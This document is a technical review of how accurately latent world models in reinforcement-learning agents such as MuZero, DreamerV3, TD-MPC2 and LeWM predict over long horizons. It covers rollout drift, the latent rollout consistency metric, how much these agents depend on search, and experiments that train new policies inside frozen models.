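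The bound describes the worst case, and real drift must eventually stop growing because latent states fill only a limited region. In *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models*, Shah and Shrestha (2026) measured drift on a chaotic equation as a fraction of the average distance between two unrelated states. Drift in their standard model reached 0.39 after about 39 steps and later levelled off near 1, where the prediction is as far from the truth as a state picked at random. *SmallWorlds* (2025) compared several models and found that error grew exponentially in one of them but rose much less with the horizon in three others.

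### Latent rollout consistency

A distance in latent space means little by itself, because each model has its own scale. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore compare the drift with how much the encoded states vary. They start one rollout at the beginning of each test episode, apply the recorded actions, and compute *latent rollout consistency* (LRC) at step H:

$$\text{LRC}(H)=1-\frac{\sum_i\lVert z_{i,H}-\hat z_{i,H}\rVert^2}{\sum_i\lVert z_{i,H}-\bar z_H\rVert^2}$$

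Here $z_{i,H}$ is the encoded state in episode i, $\hat z_{i,H}$ is the unrolled state, and $\bar z_H$ is the average encoded state at that step. The measure is the R-squared used for probes, applied to the whole latent vector and given as a percentage. DreamerV3's rollouts are random, so for it the measure uses the average of 500 rollouts from the same starting point.

A model can get a high LRC by encoding very little. In Reacher, one of the test environments, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target that moves between episodes but stays still within each one. Suppose the encoder keeps only the target's position and the dynamics function copies its input. The LRC is then 100% at every horizon, yet the latent state contains nothing about the arm. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore report probe results alongside LRC. (*world2vec*, from the same group, adds a retrieval test: the unrolled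 state has to be closer to the correct encoded state than to hundreds of others.)

LRC also gives the most weight to the latent directions that vary most. If a model stores velocity in a direction with little variance, predicting the velocity completely wrong barely lowers the score. *Traj-LeWM* (2026) instead divides the error in each dimension by that dimension's variance, so all dimensions count equally. This would expose the velocity error but also magnify errors in dimensions that contain only noise.

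As a check, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider decoded the unrolled states with probes and compared the results with the true physical states. This measure agreed well with LRC across models and environments, with a rank correlation of 0.81. The correlation for cosine similarity, which Guei and colleagues used for MuZero, was 0.78.

They also planned with CartPole's true simulator, adding noise to either the dynamics or the encoder. Noise in the dynamics lowered both reward and LRC, while probes on the encoded states still scored perfectly. When they kept the dynamics exact and added noise to the encoder, LRC collapsed but reward could stay high. So a low LRC doesn't show which part is at fault or that planning will fail.

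### Three agents in three simple environments

The main experiment uses Pendulum, CartPole and Reacher, whose states have only three to six numbers. In Pendulum, the agent swings a pole upright and balances it. In CartPole, it does the same by moving the cart the pole is attached to. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained each agent on the true state, including velocities, and separately on images, with four random seeds for each combination. They tested all the trained agents on 1,000 episodes of 100 steps per environment, using random actions, which cover a wide range of states.

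DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learned from reward and used their own controllers. LeWM has no controller for reward tasks, so it used a planner that decodes predicted latent states into physical ones and measures their distance from the goal. The table shows CartPole results, including those from an experiment that also gave image-based models the true velocities. DreamerV3 sees one image at a time but has a memory. The velocity error is a probe's average error as a percentage of the error of a control probe trained on shuffled labels.

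| Input | DreamerV3: LRC at 10 steps | Velocity error | TD-MPC2: LRC at 10 steps | Velocity error | LeWM: LRC at 10 steps | Velocity error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True state | 95.2% | 2.3% | 97.4% | 1.2% | 100.0% | 0.7% |
| Images (three frames for TD-MPC2 and LeWM) | 63.8% | 9.5% | 29.6% | 11.5% | 96.7% | 10.2% |
| The same images and true velocity | 37.9% | 8.1% | 80.8% | 1.9% | 99.6% | 1.3% |
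| One frame | – | – | 27.7% | 130.6% | 79.4% | 130.4% |
| One frame and true velocity | – | – | 79.5% | 1.8% | 99.3% | 1.3% |

All three models predict ten steps well from true states. By 30 steps, well under a second of simulated time, LRC has fallen to 81.9% for DreamerV3 and 83.4% for TD-MPC2, while LeWM is still at 99.9%. Image-based models get worse much faster, and their rollouts' average score across models approaches that of assuming nothing moves.

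Reward doesn't follow the same pattern. With one frame and the true velocity, TD-MPC2 has an LRC of only 5.0% at 30 steps but earns a reward of 865 out of about 1,000. With the same inputs, LeWM has an LRC of 94.4% and a reward of 195. LeWM has to plan the whole swing-up using its model, and the swing-up takes longer than 30 steps, so an accurate 30-step forecast isn't enough.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider repeated the measurements on each agent's own trajectories, which rarely include the states that random actions lead to. LRC was the same or lower than under random actions in every case except image-based LeWM on Reacher, where it levelled off near 70% instead of collapsing. A lower LRC here needn't mean larger errors. If a controller brings the pole upright in every episode, the encoded states vary less between episodes, and the same error then gives a lower LRC. Still, the results rule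 out the idea that these models are accurate wherever the agent actually goes.

### Missing velocities and nonlinear observations

Part of the gap between image-based models and models that use true states comes from velocity. Probes read positions about equally well from both, with errors of 0 to 7% in most conditions. Velocity errors were 3 to 22% across the environments and were clearly higher for image-based models. Prediction errors were also largest where the cart or pole moved fast.

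To test whether velocity was the cause, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave the encoder the true velocities but withheld them during the rollout. TD-MPC2's LRC at ten steps rose from 29.6% to 80.8% (see table). Without the true velocities, TD-MPC2 did little better with three frames than with one, so its rough estimate of velocity from images seems to have helped its forecasts little. DreamerV3 got worse when given the true velocities, which Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest is because the velocity reaches its posterior but not its prior. DreamerV3's velocity error, as measured by the probes, also barely changed, so its result is weak evidence about how much velocity matters.

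LeWM's one-frame model illustrates the weakness of LRC. Its LRC is 79.4% even though its velocity error is above 100%, which means the latent state is no help in estimating velocity.

In a second experiment, a fixed, invertible network of zero to three layers mixed CartPole's five state variables before they reached the encoder. LeWM's LRC and reward both fell as the number of layers rose, and it solved the task only with zero or one. A single layer here is a linear map, because the nonlinear functions come between layers, so LeWM failed as soon as the mixing became nonlinear. Missing information can't explain these failures, because the mixing was invertible. However, the experiment used only one random mixing network at each depth, so it's unclear how much the result depends on the choice of network.

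### Nudging a pendulum

*Recovered or Memorized?* compares TD-MPC2's rollouts on a pendulum with those of a memoriser that looks up the most similar recorded state and replays what followed. The score is 1 for a perfect path and 0 when the error is as large as the pendulum's own movement.

With standard settings, TD-MPC2 scored 0.58 at ten steps, against 0.28 for the memoriser, and about zero at 25 steps. At ten steps, it beat the memoriser by a statistically significant margin in six of the seven settings tested. At 25 steps, it did not significantly beat the assumption that nothing moves in any of them. Even the ten-step score doesn't require accurate physics, because simulators with substantially wrong gravity, damping and motor strength scored 0.59.

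The study also nudged the latent state and compared the effect on the model's forecast with the effect of the same nudge in the simulator. A model that predicted no effect would have an error of 1. TD-MPC2's average error was 1.00 after 5 steps, 1.61 after 10 and 2.09 after 25. This is worrying for planning, because a planner compares futures that differ in only a few actions, and a wrong response to a small change matters more than an error common to all of them. But the nudged states lay outside the training data, and the study read the forecasts with a linear map, which may have missed information that the latent states encode nonlinearly.

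### Planning with TD-MPC2's dynamics alone

TD-MPC2 may earn high reward despite its poor forecasts because its native controller looks only three steps ahead and relies on the value network for everything after that. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed the reward, value and policy networks and planned with the frozen encoder and dynamics function. A probe decoded each predicted latent state into a physical state, and the planner chose the actions that brought that state closest to the goal. They tried horizons of up to 75 steps, with three seeds for each combination.

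| Environment | Model trained on true states | Model trained on images |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | About 900, like the native controller | About 550 |
| CartPole | About 900, like the native controller | About 400 |
| Reacher | About 950 | About 950 |

On Pendulum and CartPole, planning over ten steps or fewer did little better than random actions. Longer horizons restored the performance of the models trained on true states, but the image-based models, whose long-range LRC is close to zero, levelled off far below their native controllers. Drift hardly matters on Reacher because it needs only one step of lookahead.

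The models trained on true states serve as a control, showing that the replacement planner can solve the tasks when the dynamics are good. Some of the loss in the image-based models may still come from the probe misreading unrolled states. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider conclude that the removed networks compensate for inaccurate dynamics. If so, TD-MPC2 does not need accurate dynamics beyond three steps because it has a value network.

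They also tested a much larger TD-MPC2 model (317 million parameters) that had learned 30 simulated control tasks from true states. The rank correlation between reward and LRC at 30 steps was −0.11, which is indistinguishable from zero. On most of the walking tasks, the model earned nearly the maximum reward but had an LRC near zero. LRC tended to be lower for tasks with more state variables (a correlation of −0.53), so the three simple environments probably don't exaggerate the problem. With only 30 tasks, a moderate correlation between reward and LRC in either direction is still possible, but the results show that reward can't be used as a stand-in for accurate dynamics.

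Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider describe their results as counterexamples to the assumption that good control implies an accurate model. They do not claim that every latent world model fails this way. Their three main environments are deterministic and have few variables. They did not test MuZero, for which LRC would be hard to interpret because it would count a mere difference in coordinates as drift.

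### Whether a planner needs accurate rollouts

One reply is that nobody designed these agents to represent the real environment faithfully. MuZero's designers said so, and TD-MPC2 learns its latent space partly from the rewards of a particular task. On this view, a model is good if it leads to good actions, so a low LRC is not a defect.

You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, give this reply a mathematical basis. Let D(u) be the true cost of a plan u and $\hat D(u)$ the cost that the model predicts. If the planner picks the plan $\hat u$ with the lowest predicted cost, and $u^*$ is truly the best, then

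$$D(\hat u)-D(u^*)\;\le\;2\max_u\big|\hat D(u)-D(u)\big|$$

The factor of 2 appears because the model may underestimate the cost of the chosen plan and overestimate the cost of the best one. The bound depends only on the costs of plans, so the latent states can be wrong in any way that leaves those costs unchanged. A planner doesn't strictly need accurate costs either, since it still picks the best plan if the model overstates every plan's cost by the same amount.

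You et al. also show that a low average error on recorded data doesn't guarantee a small gap, because a planner considers actions that lead outside that data. Consistent with this, Cheung and He found that lower error didn't always improve planning when they continued training LeWM on a block-pushing task. The first pass through the data cut the one-step error by 32% and raised planning success from 90% to 94.4%. Over the next four passes, the error fell by a further 11% but success did not change. Across the 15 models saved after the first pass or later, the correlation between one-step error and success was −0.01. Their evaluation can't detect differences of less than about four percentage points, so the lower error may still have had a small benefit.

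An agent can also plan badly when its rollouts are accurate. Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, studied a LeWM model that navigates between two rooms. After 75 steps, its prediction error was still only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing had moved. But it reached 26% of goals 100 steps away, because its planner measured progress by latent distance, which stops rising with true distance when the goal is far away. Replacing only this measure with a learned estimate of the number of steps to the goal raised success to 98%. The result comes from one environment and a single training run. With the originally released version of the model, which predicts less accurately, a similar estimate reached only 34%. Singh attributes this to drift, which took the predicted states outside the range where the estimate worked.

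The reply holds as long as the agent keeps its task and its value network, but it doesn't justify using the dynamics function in other ways. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider paired TD-MPC2's image-based dynamics with a new planner, the system lost much of its performance on Pendulum and CartPole, even though the goal was the same. Decoding a 30-step rollout to see what the agent expects also relies on the dynamics function, and the agent's high reward is no evidence that the decoded rollout is accurate.

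## Removing or enlarging the search: how much agents depend on planning

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed TD-MPC2's value network and kept its dynamics function. Researchers have tried the reverse with MuZero, switching off the search so that the trained agent acts without its dynamics function. They have also made the search much larger, so that the agent relies more on that function. If an agent plays equally well without searching, its score is little evidence that its predictions are accurate.

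### Three uses of search

MuZero uses search to choose moves at test time, to produce the targets that its policy prior learns to match, and to choose moves in training games, which determines the positions the agent learns from. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) calls this cycle of searching and learning to imitate the search *expert iteration*.

A trained agent can also play without searching. It encodes the screen, computes the policy prior and samples an action from it, without using the dynamics function.

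In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) trained five versions of MuZero to separate the three uses of search. "One-Step" looks only one step ahead to compute its targets and always acts from the policy prior. "Learn" uses the full search only to compute targets, and "Data" uses it only to choose moves during training. "Learn+Data" does both but doesn't search at test time. The fifth version is ordinary MuZero, which also searches at test time.

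They trained each version ten times on eight tasks. Three are simulated bodies: Acrobot (a two-part pendulum that the agent must swing up and balance), a running cheetah and a standing humanoid. Hero and Ms. Pacman are Atari games, and Minipacman is a simplified Ms. Pacman with a new maze in each episode. The last two are 9 by 9 Go and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In the table, 0 is the score of an untrained agent and 100 is ordinary MuZero's. None of these three versions searches at test time. The tasks are in order of their Learn+Data score, starting with those where the lack of search at test time lowers the score most.

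| Task | Learn+Data | Learn | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 32.6 | −0.1 | 27.7 |
| 9 by 9 Go | 55.5 | 48.8 | 34.5 |
| Humanoid | 87.7 | 77.3 | 86.2 |
| Sokoban | 88.1 | 69.4 | 0.0 |
| Ms. Pacman | 92.5 | 46.0 | 57.7 |
| Cheetah | 94.8 | 88.8 | 75.7 |
| Minipacman | 96.8 | 67.6 | 104.9 |
| Hero | 100.3 | 91.9 | 109.4 |
| Median | 90.3 | 68.5 | 66.7 |

One-Step has a median of 46.7, so search during training accounts for most of the improvement. Search at test time adds only about ten points to the median, but it has a large effect in Acrobot and Go. Without it, the Acrobot score falls from 620 to 203, and the Go agent's win rate against a strong amateur-level program falls from 72% to 40%. The normalised score also understates the effect in Sokoban, where the agent solves 97% of puzzles with search and 85% without it, a fivefold increase in failures.

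Some tasks need a particular use of search during training. The Sokoban agent learns nothing if search only chooses its moves, and the Acrobot agent learns nothing if search only supplies its targets. Acrobot's failure seems to come partly from a poor model, because the Learn version earned some reward when Hamrick and colleagues also trained the model to reconstruct observations. Otherwise, reconstruction hardly changed the pattern on the five tasks where they tried it.

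The gap between One-Step and the other versions somewhat overstates the effect of search, because the versions also differ in how their models are trained. One-Step's model learns to predict only one step ahead, while the others learn to predict five.

Removing the search may not remove all planning. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts an agent as planning if it chooses actions by forming plans and evaluating their predicted consequences, even without an explicit world model. By that definition, a MuZero agent that acts from its policy prior might still plan inside its encoder and policy network. The results in the table show only how well an agent plays without its dynamics function, so they can't show whether the rest of the network plans.

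### Training with shallow or very small searches

Hamrick and colleagues also limited the depth of the search during training, without changing the number of simulations, and then tested the policy prior alone. In most tasks, depth made little difference. Two steps were enough for reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go, although performance in Go kept improving with depth (a rank correlation of 0.96). In Minipacman, deeper trees made the policy worse (−0.88).

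So when training a policy, the dynamics function often needs to be useful for only about two steps, and the value network estimates the return after that. TD-MPC2 similarly plans three steps ahead and uses a value estimate for the rest.

MuZero can also learn with few simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained it on Ms. Pacman with six, fewer than the game's eight possible actions. It still learned an effective policy, though it scored much higher when trained with more simulations. Hamrick and colleagues found that even two simulations could be enough in Ms. Pacman after they replaced MuZero's usual policy target, which is based on visit counts and works poorly when there are few visits.

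Very small searches can make a policy worse. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example in which three actions are worth 0, 0 and 1, and the policy prior gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. An agent that samples from the prior earns 0.2 on average. A search with two simulations that tries the two most probable actions and picks the better one always earns 0, so training the prior to imitate this search would lower the agent's average reward.

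Their agent, Gumbel MuZero, avoids this problem by choosing which actions to try at random. It takes the logarithm of each action's prior probability, called its logit, and adds a random number g(a) drawn from a Gumbel distribution. The action with the highest total is then an exact random sample from the prior, and the n highest are a sample of n different actions. The search evaluates those n actions and chooses

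$$A=\arg\max_{a\,\in\,\text{top }n}\big[g(a)+\text{logit}(a)+\sigma(q(a))\big]$$

where q(a) is the value that the search finds and σ is any increasing function. Without the last term, the agent would act exactly as the prior does. Adding the term can change the choice only to an action with a higher value, so on average the result is at least as good as the prior. In the example, the third action is among the two sampled about 49% of the time. If σ gives enough weight to value, the average reward therefore rises from 0.2 to 0.49.

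This guarantee holds only if the values are correct. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026), which builds on the method, also lists reliable value estimates and correct backups among its assumptions. In Gumbel MuZero the values come from the learned model, so the proof doesn't cover searches with an inaccurate model. But a search with two simulations relies very little on the model, because it applies the dynamics function just once to each of two actions.

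Danihelka and colleagues report that Gumbel MuZero matches the best earlier results on Go, chess and Atari, and does significantly better than earlier agents with few simulations. *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022) reports a similar advantage in 2048, a number puzzle with random events. With two simulations, an agent that combined Gumbel MuZero with Stochastic MuZero, a version of MuZero for random environments, learned well, while Stochastic MuZero alone apparently couldn't learn. However, Danihelka and colleagues trained their 9 by 9 Go agents with between 2 and 200 simulations per move and tested them all with 800. Their Go results are therefore about how much search an agent needs in order to learn, and don't show how well it would play with only two simulations.

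Muesli (Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues, 2021) matched MuZero's Atari results without deep search, acting directly from its policy network. It still learns a model as an extra training task, so learning to predict may help an Atari agent even if it never uses the predictions to look far ahead, perhaps by improving what its encoder learns.

Search remains more useful in board games. *MiniZero* (Wu, Guei and colleagues, 2023) compared MuZero, AlphaZero and their Gumbel versions on 9 by 9 Go, Othello and 57 Atari games. More simulations generally produced stronger play in the two board games, but results on Atari varied from game to game. The study also tested searches that started very small and grew during training. For example, a schedule that rises from 2 simulations per move to 200 can use the same total as a constant 16 per move. The rising schedules produced significantly stronger agents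 in both board games, probably because large searches are wasted early in training, when the value network can't yet judge the positions they reach.

### Larger searches at test time

Researchers can give a trained agent a larger search than it used during training. The extra simulations extend further ahead and include less likely moves, so the search relies more on the model's predictions.

| Study | Task | Simulations in training | Effect of a larger search |
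|---|---|---|---|
| Schrittwieser and colleagues | Go | 800 | Stronger, up to about 100 times the training search |
| Schrittwieser and colleagues | 57 Atari games | 50 | Better up to about 100 simulations, then flat or slightly worse |
| Hamrick and colleagues | Acrobot, Sokoban | 50, 25 | Slightly better |
| Hamrick and colleagues | Cheetah, Humanoid, Hero, Ms. Pacman | 50 | No clear effect |
| Hamrick and colleagues | Minipacman | 10 | Worse |
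| Guei and colleagues | Go, Gomoku | 16 | Stronger |
| Guei and colleagues | Pong | 18 | No change |
| Guei and colleagues | Breakout, Ms. Pacman | 18 | Worse once simulations reach the thousands |

The Go result is the best evidence that MuZero's dynamics function can support long searches. Schrittwieser and colleagues gave the agent up to ten seconds per move, compared with about a tenth of a second in training, and it performed as well as AlphaZero did with a perfect simulator. On Atari, MuZero played well even with a single simulation, which means choosing actions from the policy network alone. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that search helps less on Atari because the model is less accurate there.

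Hamrick and colleagues also replaced the learned model with the real simulator at test time, which provides a check on that explanation. If errors in the dynamics function were the main limit, the agents should have improved considerably. Across the seven tasks other than Go, searches of 25 to 625 simulations with the real simulator scored a median of only about two points higher than ordinary MuZero. With the learned model, searches of 625 simulations scored a median of 4.7 points lower than ordinary MuZero. In most of these tasks, then, search adds little even when predictions are perfect, so a flat curve is weak evidence of a bad model.

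Ms. Pacman is an exception, since its score more than doubled with 625 simulations on the real simulator. Some of that gain comes from the fact that the simulator tracks exactly when the ghosts stop being edible, which the agent can't work out from the few frames it sees.

Guei and colleagues' results have a similar complication, because their Pong agent already gets close to a perfect score and more search couldn't help it much however good the model was. Breakout and Ms. Pacman are more informative, because the larger search makes a trained agent worse in those games. The earlier Atari average hardly fell with large searches, but it covers 57 games, and scores in some of them could have fallen more. Guei and colleagues' agents are also smaller than DeepMind's and trained with fewer simulations, so DeepMind's agent might not have the same weakness.

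A search can also reach further without using more simulations. In *OptionZero*, Huang, Peng and colleagues (2025) changed MuZero so that its dynamics function can predict the result of several actions at once. They trained agents on 26 Atari games with sequences of up to one, three or six actions, where a limit of one is ordinary MuZero. As the limit increased, the average depth of the search tree rose from 14.5 steps to 20.7 and then 24.9. The mean score, as a percentage of human performance, rose from 923% to 1,054%, then fell to 1,026%. In Hero, the tree became about half as deep while the score rose by 47%. The new design also changes how the agent trains and lets it commit to several actions at a time, so these scores can't isolate the effect of depth.

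Even the ordinary agent in that experiment searched 14.5 steps deep on average, nearly three times the five steps that MuZero's standard training unrolls. The model's errors grow beyond five steps, so it is surprising that large searches don't hurt performance more.

### Whether averaging cancels the model's errors

Guei and colleagues' explanation is that the search doesn't rely on any single prediction. It judges an action by the average value of all the nodes it has visited below it. If action i has a true value of μ and the value found on visit j has an error δ, the average after n visits is

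$$\bar X_i=\mu_i+\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i}\delta_{i,j}$$

If the errors centre on zero, overestimates and underestimates cancel as visits add up, even if individual errors get larger deeper in the tree. Guei and colleagues point out that the standard proof that tree search eventually finds the best action still holds with such errors. In their Go measurements, averaging removed much of the error, which supports the idea. They averaged over 15 and 30 steps, which match the average tree depths in Go with 400 and with over 10,000 simulations, respectively.

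But errors don't always centre on zero, as the Pong measurements showed. A bias shared by every action needn't affect the agent's choices, but one that differs between actions can change how the agent ranks them, and more visits won't remove it. Lindenberg and Chitta found that overvaluation grew with depth, so branches of different depths would be biased by different amounts.

The errors also have to be reasonably independent. Suppose one action is worth 0.50 and another 0.45, and every value estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. With one estimate for each action, the search ranks the worse one higher 36% of the time. Averaging 25 independent estimates of each reduces this to 4%. But if the dynamics function puts Breakout's ball in the wrong place on the first step, every later state in that branch is computed from that wrong position. If the errors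 within each branch have a correlation of 0.25, averaging 25 estimates reduces the error rate only to 25%, and more estimates cannot bring it below 24%.

Choosing the action with the highest estimated value creates a further problem, even when the errors average zero, because the planner tends to pick an action whose value is overestimated. If ten equally good actions have estimates with independent normal errors and a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest estimate will be too high by about 0.15 on average. With 1,000 actions, the average excess is about 0.32. A larger search compares more possible futures, so it has more chances to find one that the model overestimates. The agent's forecast is then too optimistic, but the agent loses reward only if the action it chooses is worse than the others.

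MuZero's search has some protection against overrating actions. It returns most often to the actions that look best, so an action that looked good by chance gets more estimates, which tend to pull its average back down. This works only if the new errors are independent of the old ones. When a whole branch shares the same mistake, further visits repeat it. Underrated actions get less protection because the search rarely returns to them.

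Hamrick and colleagues tested a planner without these protections, using *breadth-first search*, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper. Their version passes the highest value it finds back up the tree, instead of the average, and doesn't use the policy prior. Performance collapsed with any amount of search. In Sokoban, five simulations are enough to try each of the five actions once and pick the one with the highest value, yet the agent did much worse than with no search. The same collapse occurred with the real simulator, so errors in the value network were enough to cause it. The experiment removed both averaging and the policy prior, so it doesn't separate their effects. Hamrick and colleagues emphasise the prior, which keeps the search away from unlikely actions whose values are less reliable.

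They also ran a test to help separate errors in the dynamics function from errors in the other networks. They trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes, then tested them on unfamiliar mazes with increasingly large searches. With the learned model, scores rose very slightly up to 125 simulations and then dropped sharply. With the real simulator, scores didn't start to fall until 3,125 simulations. Errors in the dynamics function therefore made large searches harmful much sooner, but errors in the value network and the policy prior eventually made them harmful even when every predicted state was correct.

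## Testing learned models on behaviour they were not trained on

An agent's model is trained mostly on the agent's own play, so testing it on that play covers situations like those in its training data. Planning also requires comparing the agent's usual actions with alternatives, and Grimm and colleagues' bound on a MuZero-like loss doesn't cover that comparison. To test trained models beyond the agent's own policy, researchers have used them to evaluate actions the agent is unlikely to take, train new policies and pursue new goals.

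### Value prediction error in MuZero

He and colleagues trained 30 MuZero agents on Cart Pole, 30 on Lunar Lander, where the agent fires engines to land a spacecraft, and 20 on Breakout. All three environments were deterministic. To test a model, they took a state and a sequence of h actions and compared the rewards that the sequence really earns with those the model predicts:

$$E_h=\Big|\sum_{k=1}^{h}\gamma^{k-1}\big(r_{t+k}-\hat r_t^{\,k}\big)\Big|$$

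This is the *value prediction error*. It leaves out the value network, so it tests only the encoder and the dynamics function. To get the error for a whole policy, He and colleagues averaged the difference over the sequences the policy would produce and then took the absolute value, which lets overestimates and underestimates cancel.

Even for the agent's own policy, the error was close to zero over a step or two but rose steadily as the horizon increased to the number of steps unrolled in training, which was ten in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout. He et al. conclude that the models aren't fully value-equivalent even for the policy that collected their data.

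A model can have the right value and still fail this test over a short horizon. For example, the model that merges rooms A and B predicts a reward of 0.45 for the first wait, when the actual reward is 0.9 or 0, although its total value is exact. But mistimed rewards of this kind should cancel out as the horizon grows, whereas MuZero's errors grew with it.

### Unlikely actions and later policies

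He and colleagues next measured the error for every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole (256 of them) and every sequence of four in the other two environments. They ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to take them. Less likely sequences had larger errors in all three environments and at every stage of training they examined. The pattern seemed to strengthen with training, possibly because the agent varied its behaviour less.

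Cart Pole shows how this could happen. The agent gets a point for every step that the pole stays up, and a well-trained agent rarely drops it. A model that predicts one point per step, whatever the agent does, would therefore be almost perfectly accurate on the agent's own play. If an unusual sequence of actions topples the pole after five of eight steps, that model would overestimate the total by about three points. It would also be useless for planning, since it gives every action the same value.

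*On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) proves that a model with a small error on the agent's own behaviour can have a much larger error on other behaviour. Suppose the model's mistake is proportional to how far an action departs from the agent's usual choice, and let ρ be the variance of those departures in the training data. If the mistake adds δ to the average squared error in training, it adds δ/ρ when the departures have a variance of 1. With ρ = 0.01, a mistake that adds only 0.001 in training adds 0.1 on the more varied actions. If the agent never departs from its usual choice, the data can't distinguish a correct model from one that ignores the action. The theorem constructs the worst mistake of this kind, so a typical model's error may be smaller.

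Planning also has to identify policies that are better than the current one. He and colleagues saved each agent at several points in training and used the model from one point to evaluate the agent's policy from another. Models were most accurate on the policy from their own point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later policies. If a model doesn't give a good policy a high estimate, it can't help the search find that policy. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because policies can't differ much in the points they score over five steps. When He and colleagues extended the horizon to 50 steps, errors grew considerably in all three environments and the mismatch between models and policies became more pronounced.

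### Search without the policy prior

To see how these errors affect planning, He and colleagues gave MuZero's tree search equal prior probabilities for all actions, so that the priors would not favour familiar ones. They also replaced the value network with random rollouts inside the model, of up to 16 steps in Cart Pole, 128 in Lunar Lander and 32 in Breakout. This prevented a good value network from compensating for a bad model. As a control, they ran the same search on the real simulator.

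| Search with the learned model | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | Works partly, far below the simulator | Fails completely | Fails completely |
| MuZero's policy prior | Beats the prior alone, given enough simulations | Beats the prior alone, given enough simulations | Doesn't beat the prior alone |

Even where search with the prior helped, it helped much less than the same search on the real simulator, so model errors limited the improvement.

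The policy prior speeds up any search, including one with a perfect simulator. With a learned model, it also seems to keep the search where the model is accurate. The prior is trained to imitate the agent's behaviour, which also produced the model's training data, so the model tends to be accurate for the actions the prior favours. He et al. tested this in Cart Pole after 2,000 training steps. With the prior, the search stayed closer to the agent's usual actions, and the model made smaller errors along the simulated paths. The drawback is that the prior steers the search away from unusual actions even when they are good.

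Random rollouts are a harsh test because random behaviour is about as far from a trained agent's as possible. In normal use, with the value network in place, MuZero's search beat its policy prior throughout training in all three environments. He and colleagues note that the value network may explain part of this advantage. They speculate that the model helps mainly by giving MuZero a more powerful representation of values and policies, and adds relatively little as a simulator. This fits Hamrick and colleagues' finding that most tasks needed little search at test time, although Go is a clear exception.

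### New policies inside frozen models

Dreamer trains its policy entirely on experience simulated by its learned model, so it should in principle be possible to train a new policy in that model too. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* with DreamerV3, DIAMOND, TWISTER, STORM and Simulus. TWISTER and STORM resemble Dreamer but predict latent states with a transformer, and Simulus predicts discrete image tokens. Each agent learned Pong from 100,000 steps of real play.

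Lu and colleagues then froze each agent's world model and trained a new policy from scratch inside it, using that agent's usual learning method and no further real play. They tested each original and new policy in 20 real games. The first player to reach 21 points wins. The score is the agent's points minus its opponent's, so it ranges from −21 to 21.

| Agent | Original policy | New policy from the frozen model |
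|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Random play averages −20.7, so the policies from the DreamerV3 and STORM models had learned nothing useful. DreamerV3's original policy also lost to its opponent on average, so the contrast between a strong agent and a weak model applies only to the other four.

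To look for the causes, Lu and colleagues let a separate policy, trained on the real game, play inside each frozen model for up to 512 steps. The models had generated consistent-looking games with the agents' own policies, but with the separate policy, the ball vanished in DreamerV3's model and the player's paddle vanished in DIAMOND's. In TWISTER's model, the ball and paddle collided in impossible ways, and in Simulus's, the ball reversed direction for no reason. In STORM's, the paddle did not respond to actions. Lu and colleagues picked these examples by eye and gave no count of how often each failure occurred. Several of the failures involve the ball, so they proposed adding a reconstruction loss for important objects.

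The gap also appears in most of the games in Atari100K, a benchmark of 26 games with 100,000 steps of play each. Lu and colleagues left DIAMOND out of this test because of the compute it requires.

| Agent | New policy worse | Tied | New policy better |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 23 | 2 | 1 |
| TWISTER | 22 | 1 | 3 |
| Simulus | 22 | 1 | 3 |
| STORM | 26 | 0 | 0 |

The gaps in score varied widely. Simulus's new policy scored 138 in Breakout against the original policy's 162, and 30.8 in Freeway against 31.6, so a new policy could be trained fairly well in those models. STORM's new policies scored zero in 13 games, and random play scores above zero in 12 of them. A policy that does worse than random probably repeats a useless action, which would fit a model that responds poorly to actions.

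All these results come from one training run per agent and one new policy per model. The 20 test games show how much a policy's score varies from game to game, but not how much it would change if the agent were trained again. A 30-point difference in four of five Pong agents is unlikely to be luck, but the small differences in individual games could be.

To pass this test, a model also needs more than accurate predictions of ordinary play. Training pushes a new policy towards whatever scores well in the model, including actions that score well only because the model is wrong. Because the model is frozen, it is not updated with the real games that would expose these errors. This is the same overestimation by selection described earlier, but it occurs over a whole training run instead of a single search.

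### Whether a model only has to be right locally

Lu and colleagues suggest that such a model may act as a "local data augmentor". It would generate extra experience similar to the current policy's, and constant updates from real play would keep it accurate there as the policy changes. If so, freezing the model while the agent continues to train should hurt performance, and freezing it earlier should hurt more.

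The Pong models were frozen after 50%, 75% or 100% of the normal training length, while everything else continued training to 150%. The agents kept collecting real games throughout.

| Model frozen at | DreamerV3 | DIAMOND | TWISTER | Simulus | STORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −19.0 | 16.2 | 19.2 | 20.5 | −7.2 |
| 75% | −21.0 | 14.5 | 7.4 | 18.2 | 11.6 |
| 100% | −21.0 | 11.4 | 8.8 | 18.9 | 20.0 |
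| Never | 1.0 | 20.8 | 21.0 | 14.8 | 20.4 |

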